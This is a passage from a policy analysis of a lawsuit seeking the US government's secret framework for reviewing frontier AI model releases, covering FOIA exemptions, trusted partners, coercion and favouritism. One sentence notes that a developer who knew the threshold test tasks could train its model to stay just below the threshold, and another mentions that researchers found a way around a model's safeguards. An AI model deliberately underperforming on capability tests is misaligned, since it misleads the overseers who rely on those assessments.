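The government's main reason for withholding the framework, national security, is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August. FOIA's national security exemption covers only properly classified information. The government may have classified the framework after the official spoke, which US rules have allowed even after someone requests a document, or the official may have been mistaken. If the framework was already classified when the companies reviewed it, their representatives would have needed security clearances.

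The other grounds also have weaknesses. The 2015 Act protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government, and a procedure written by officials does not obviously qualify. A separate exemption protects internal deliberations and communications with the president, but courts have generally refused to let agencies use the protection for deliberations to hide rules they apply. In *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a judge in the same federal court ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because the government had circulated it well beyond the president's close advisers. But judges defer much more to officials when a document is classified, so the government could still win.

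### What the government could publish

The government could release much of this material without helping an attacker. The table includes the classified threshold, although Protect Democracy did not ask for it.

| Item | Government's grounds | What it could publish | What it should keep secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review procedure | National security, the 2015 Act and internal deliberations | The steps, deadlines and deciding officials, and how a developer can object | How the developer and government protect the model from theft |
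| Legal authority | Internal deliberations and legal advice | The statutes it relies on | Its lawyers' advice and earlier drafts |
| Trusted partners | National security, the 2015 Act and commercial confidentiality | The selection criteria and the number of partners by sector and country, with names later | Names while early access continues |
| Classified threshold | Not at issue in the lawsuit | The type of ability tested, the date officials set the threshold, and whether each model crossed it | The test tasks and detailed scores |
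| GOLD EAGLE terms | None, because the index lists no such record | The standard terms and the members | Flaws that nobody has fixed yet |

The case for publication is strongest for the procedure. A foreign spy would gain little from knowing which official signs a decision or how many days a review lasts. Details of the high-security environment could help a thief, but the government could black them out. The document may change, but that is a poor reason to hide it, since agencies regularly revise published guidance and could date each version.

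Naming a statute would not help an attacker either. The government has a fair claim to keep its lawyers' advice private, but it could publish its conclusion without the advice. It may believe it needs no special authority to accept access that companies offer voluntarily. That argument is respectable, and publishing it would let critics respond.

Whether to name the trusted partners is a harder question. The government says their names come from confidential customer lists, and Anthropic or OpenAI could reasonably object to showing rivals who their best customers are. Hackers who wanted a powerful unreleased model might also attack the least secure company on the list. Both concerns fade after a general release, so officials could publish the names then. If a model may never have a general release, as with Mythos 5, the government could publish them on a fixed date, such as six months after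 access begins.

But the list is also where companies would gain most from favouritism. A bank or security company that gets a model weeks before its competitors can find flaws in its own systems first, or build products that the others can't yet offer. Criteria published in advance would let excluded companies argue that they qualified.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the threshold, because a developer that knew the test tasks could train its model to stay just below the threshold. But the June order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so some developers may know far more about the threshold than the people who want to check how officials apply it.

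### Voluntary review or licensing

Protect Democracy calls the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime". The administration can answer that the June order rules out mandatory licensing. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI also treated its own restrictions as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

The critics' best evidence is Kessler's answer to a congressman who asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. OpenAI accepted its limit two weeks after Commerce forced its main competitor's newest models offline. OpenAI may have agreed willingly, but it had seen what could happen to a company that released a model the government considered dangerous.

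The threat is weaker if Commerce's legal theory is as doubtful as the Harvard Law Review essay suggests, because an AI company might win in court. But the company could lose weeks of sales while waiting for a ruling, so a Commerce letter can be effective even if a judge would eventually strike it down.

A developer under this system also lacks some of the protections of a real licence. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic spent weeks testing its safeguards with the US government and others, but Commerce still acted three days after the launch. A statute could give a licensed developer published conditions, reasons for a withdrawal and a right to appeal. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

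"Voluntary under threat" is probably the most accurate description of the framework. The case for calling it licensing would weaken if a developer refused review of a covered model and released it without trouble. No such case is publicly known, but outsiders might not recognise one because the list of covered models is secret.

The secrecy also favours the companies that have read the rules, because they can plan a release around the review and hire the right staff, while a newcomer has to guess. This matters mainly to developers of closed models near the threshold, since smaller systems and open models fall outside the framework. The companies at the August meeting may also have been able to change the draft, but nobody has published what they asked for.

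### Capture or favouritism

These facts don't establish regulatory capture, though there is some evidence of industry influence. The June order told agencies to design the framework with developers, and Anthropic wrote that it had worked closely with officials on the order's approach for the ten weeks to the end of June. The order didn't give academics or consumer groups a similar role. But officials need developers' help to test their models, and outsiders can't tell whether the unpublished rules are too weak, too strict or about right.

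The suspension of Fable 5 counts against simple capture by Anthropic, since it shut down the company's best product, but the regulator might have been serving another company. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the models' guardrails with the White House before Commerce sent its letter. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this, but told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". Amazon had mixed interests because it sells access to Anthropic's models and also develops its own. Its researchers had also found a real way around the safeguards. A contact log would show when Amazon called and what it asked for, but not whether the call changed anyone's mind.

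Much of the critics' fear concerns the president and his staff, not industry. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of using its regulatory power to make companies compete for favourable treatment and of retaliating against AI companies that refused certain uses of their technology. In August, a federal judge gave the second charge some support, ruling that several government actions against Anthropic, including the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, were "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). The ruling doesn't show that Commerce had the same motive in June. If Commerce did, the failure would be political favouritism, which can either help or harm an industry.

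The 28 withheld messages could help test for both. A reader could check whether the chosen partners had unusual ties to a developer or to the White House. But the reader would also need to know which companies sought access and did not get it. Protect Democracy originally asked for the companies that officials had considered as well as those taking part. Its narrowed request covers only the documents that identify the trusted partners, so even if the group wins, it may not learn which companies officials turned down.
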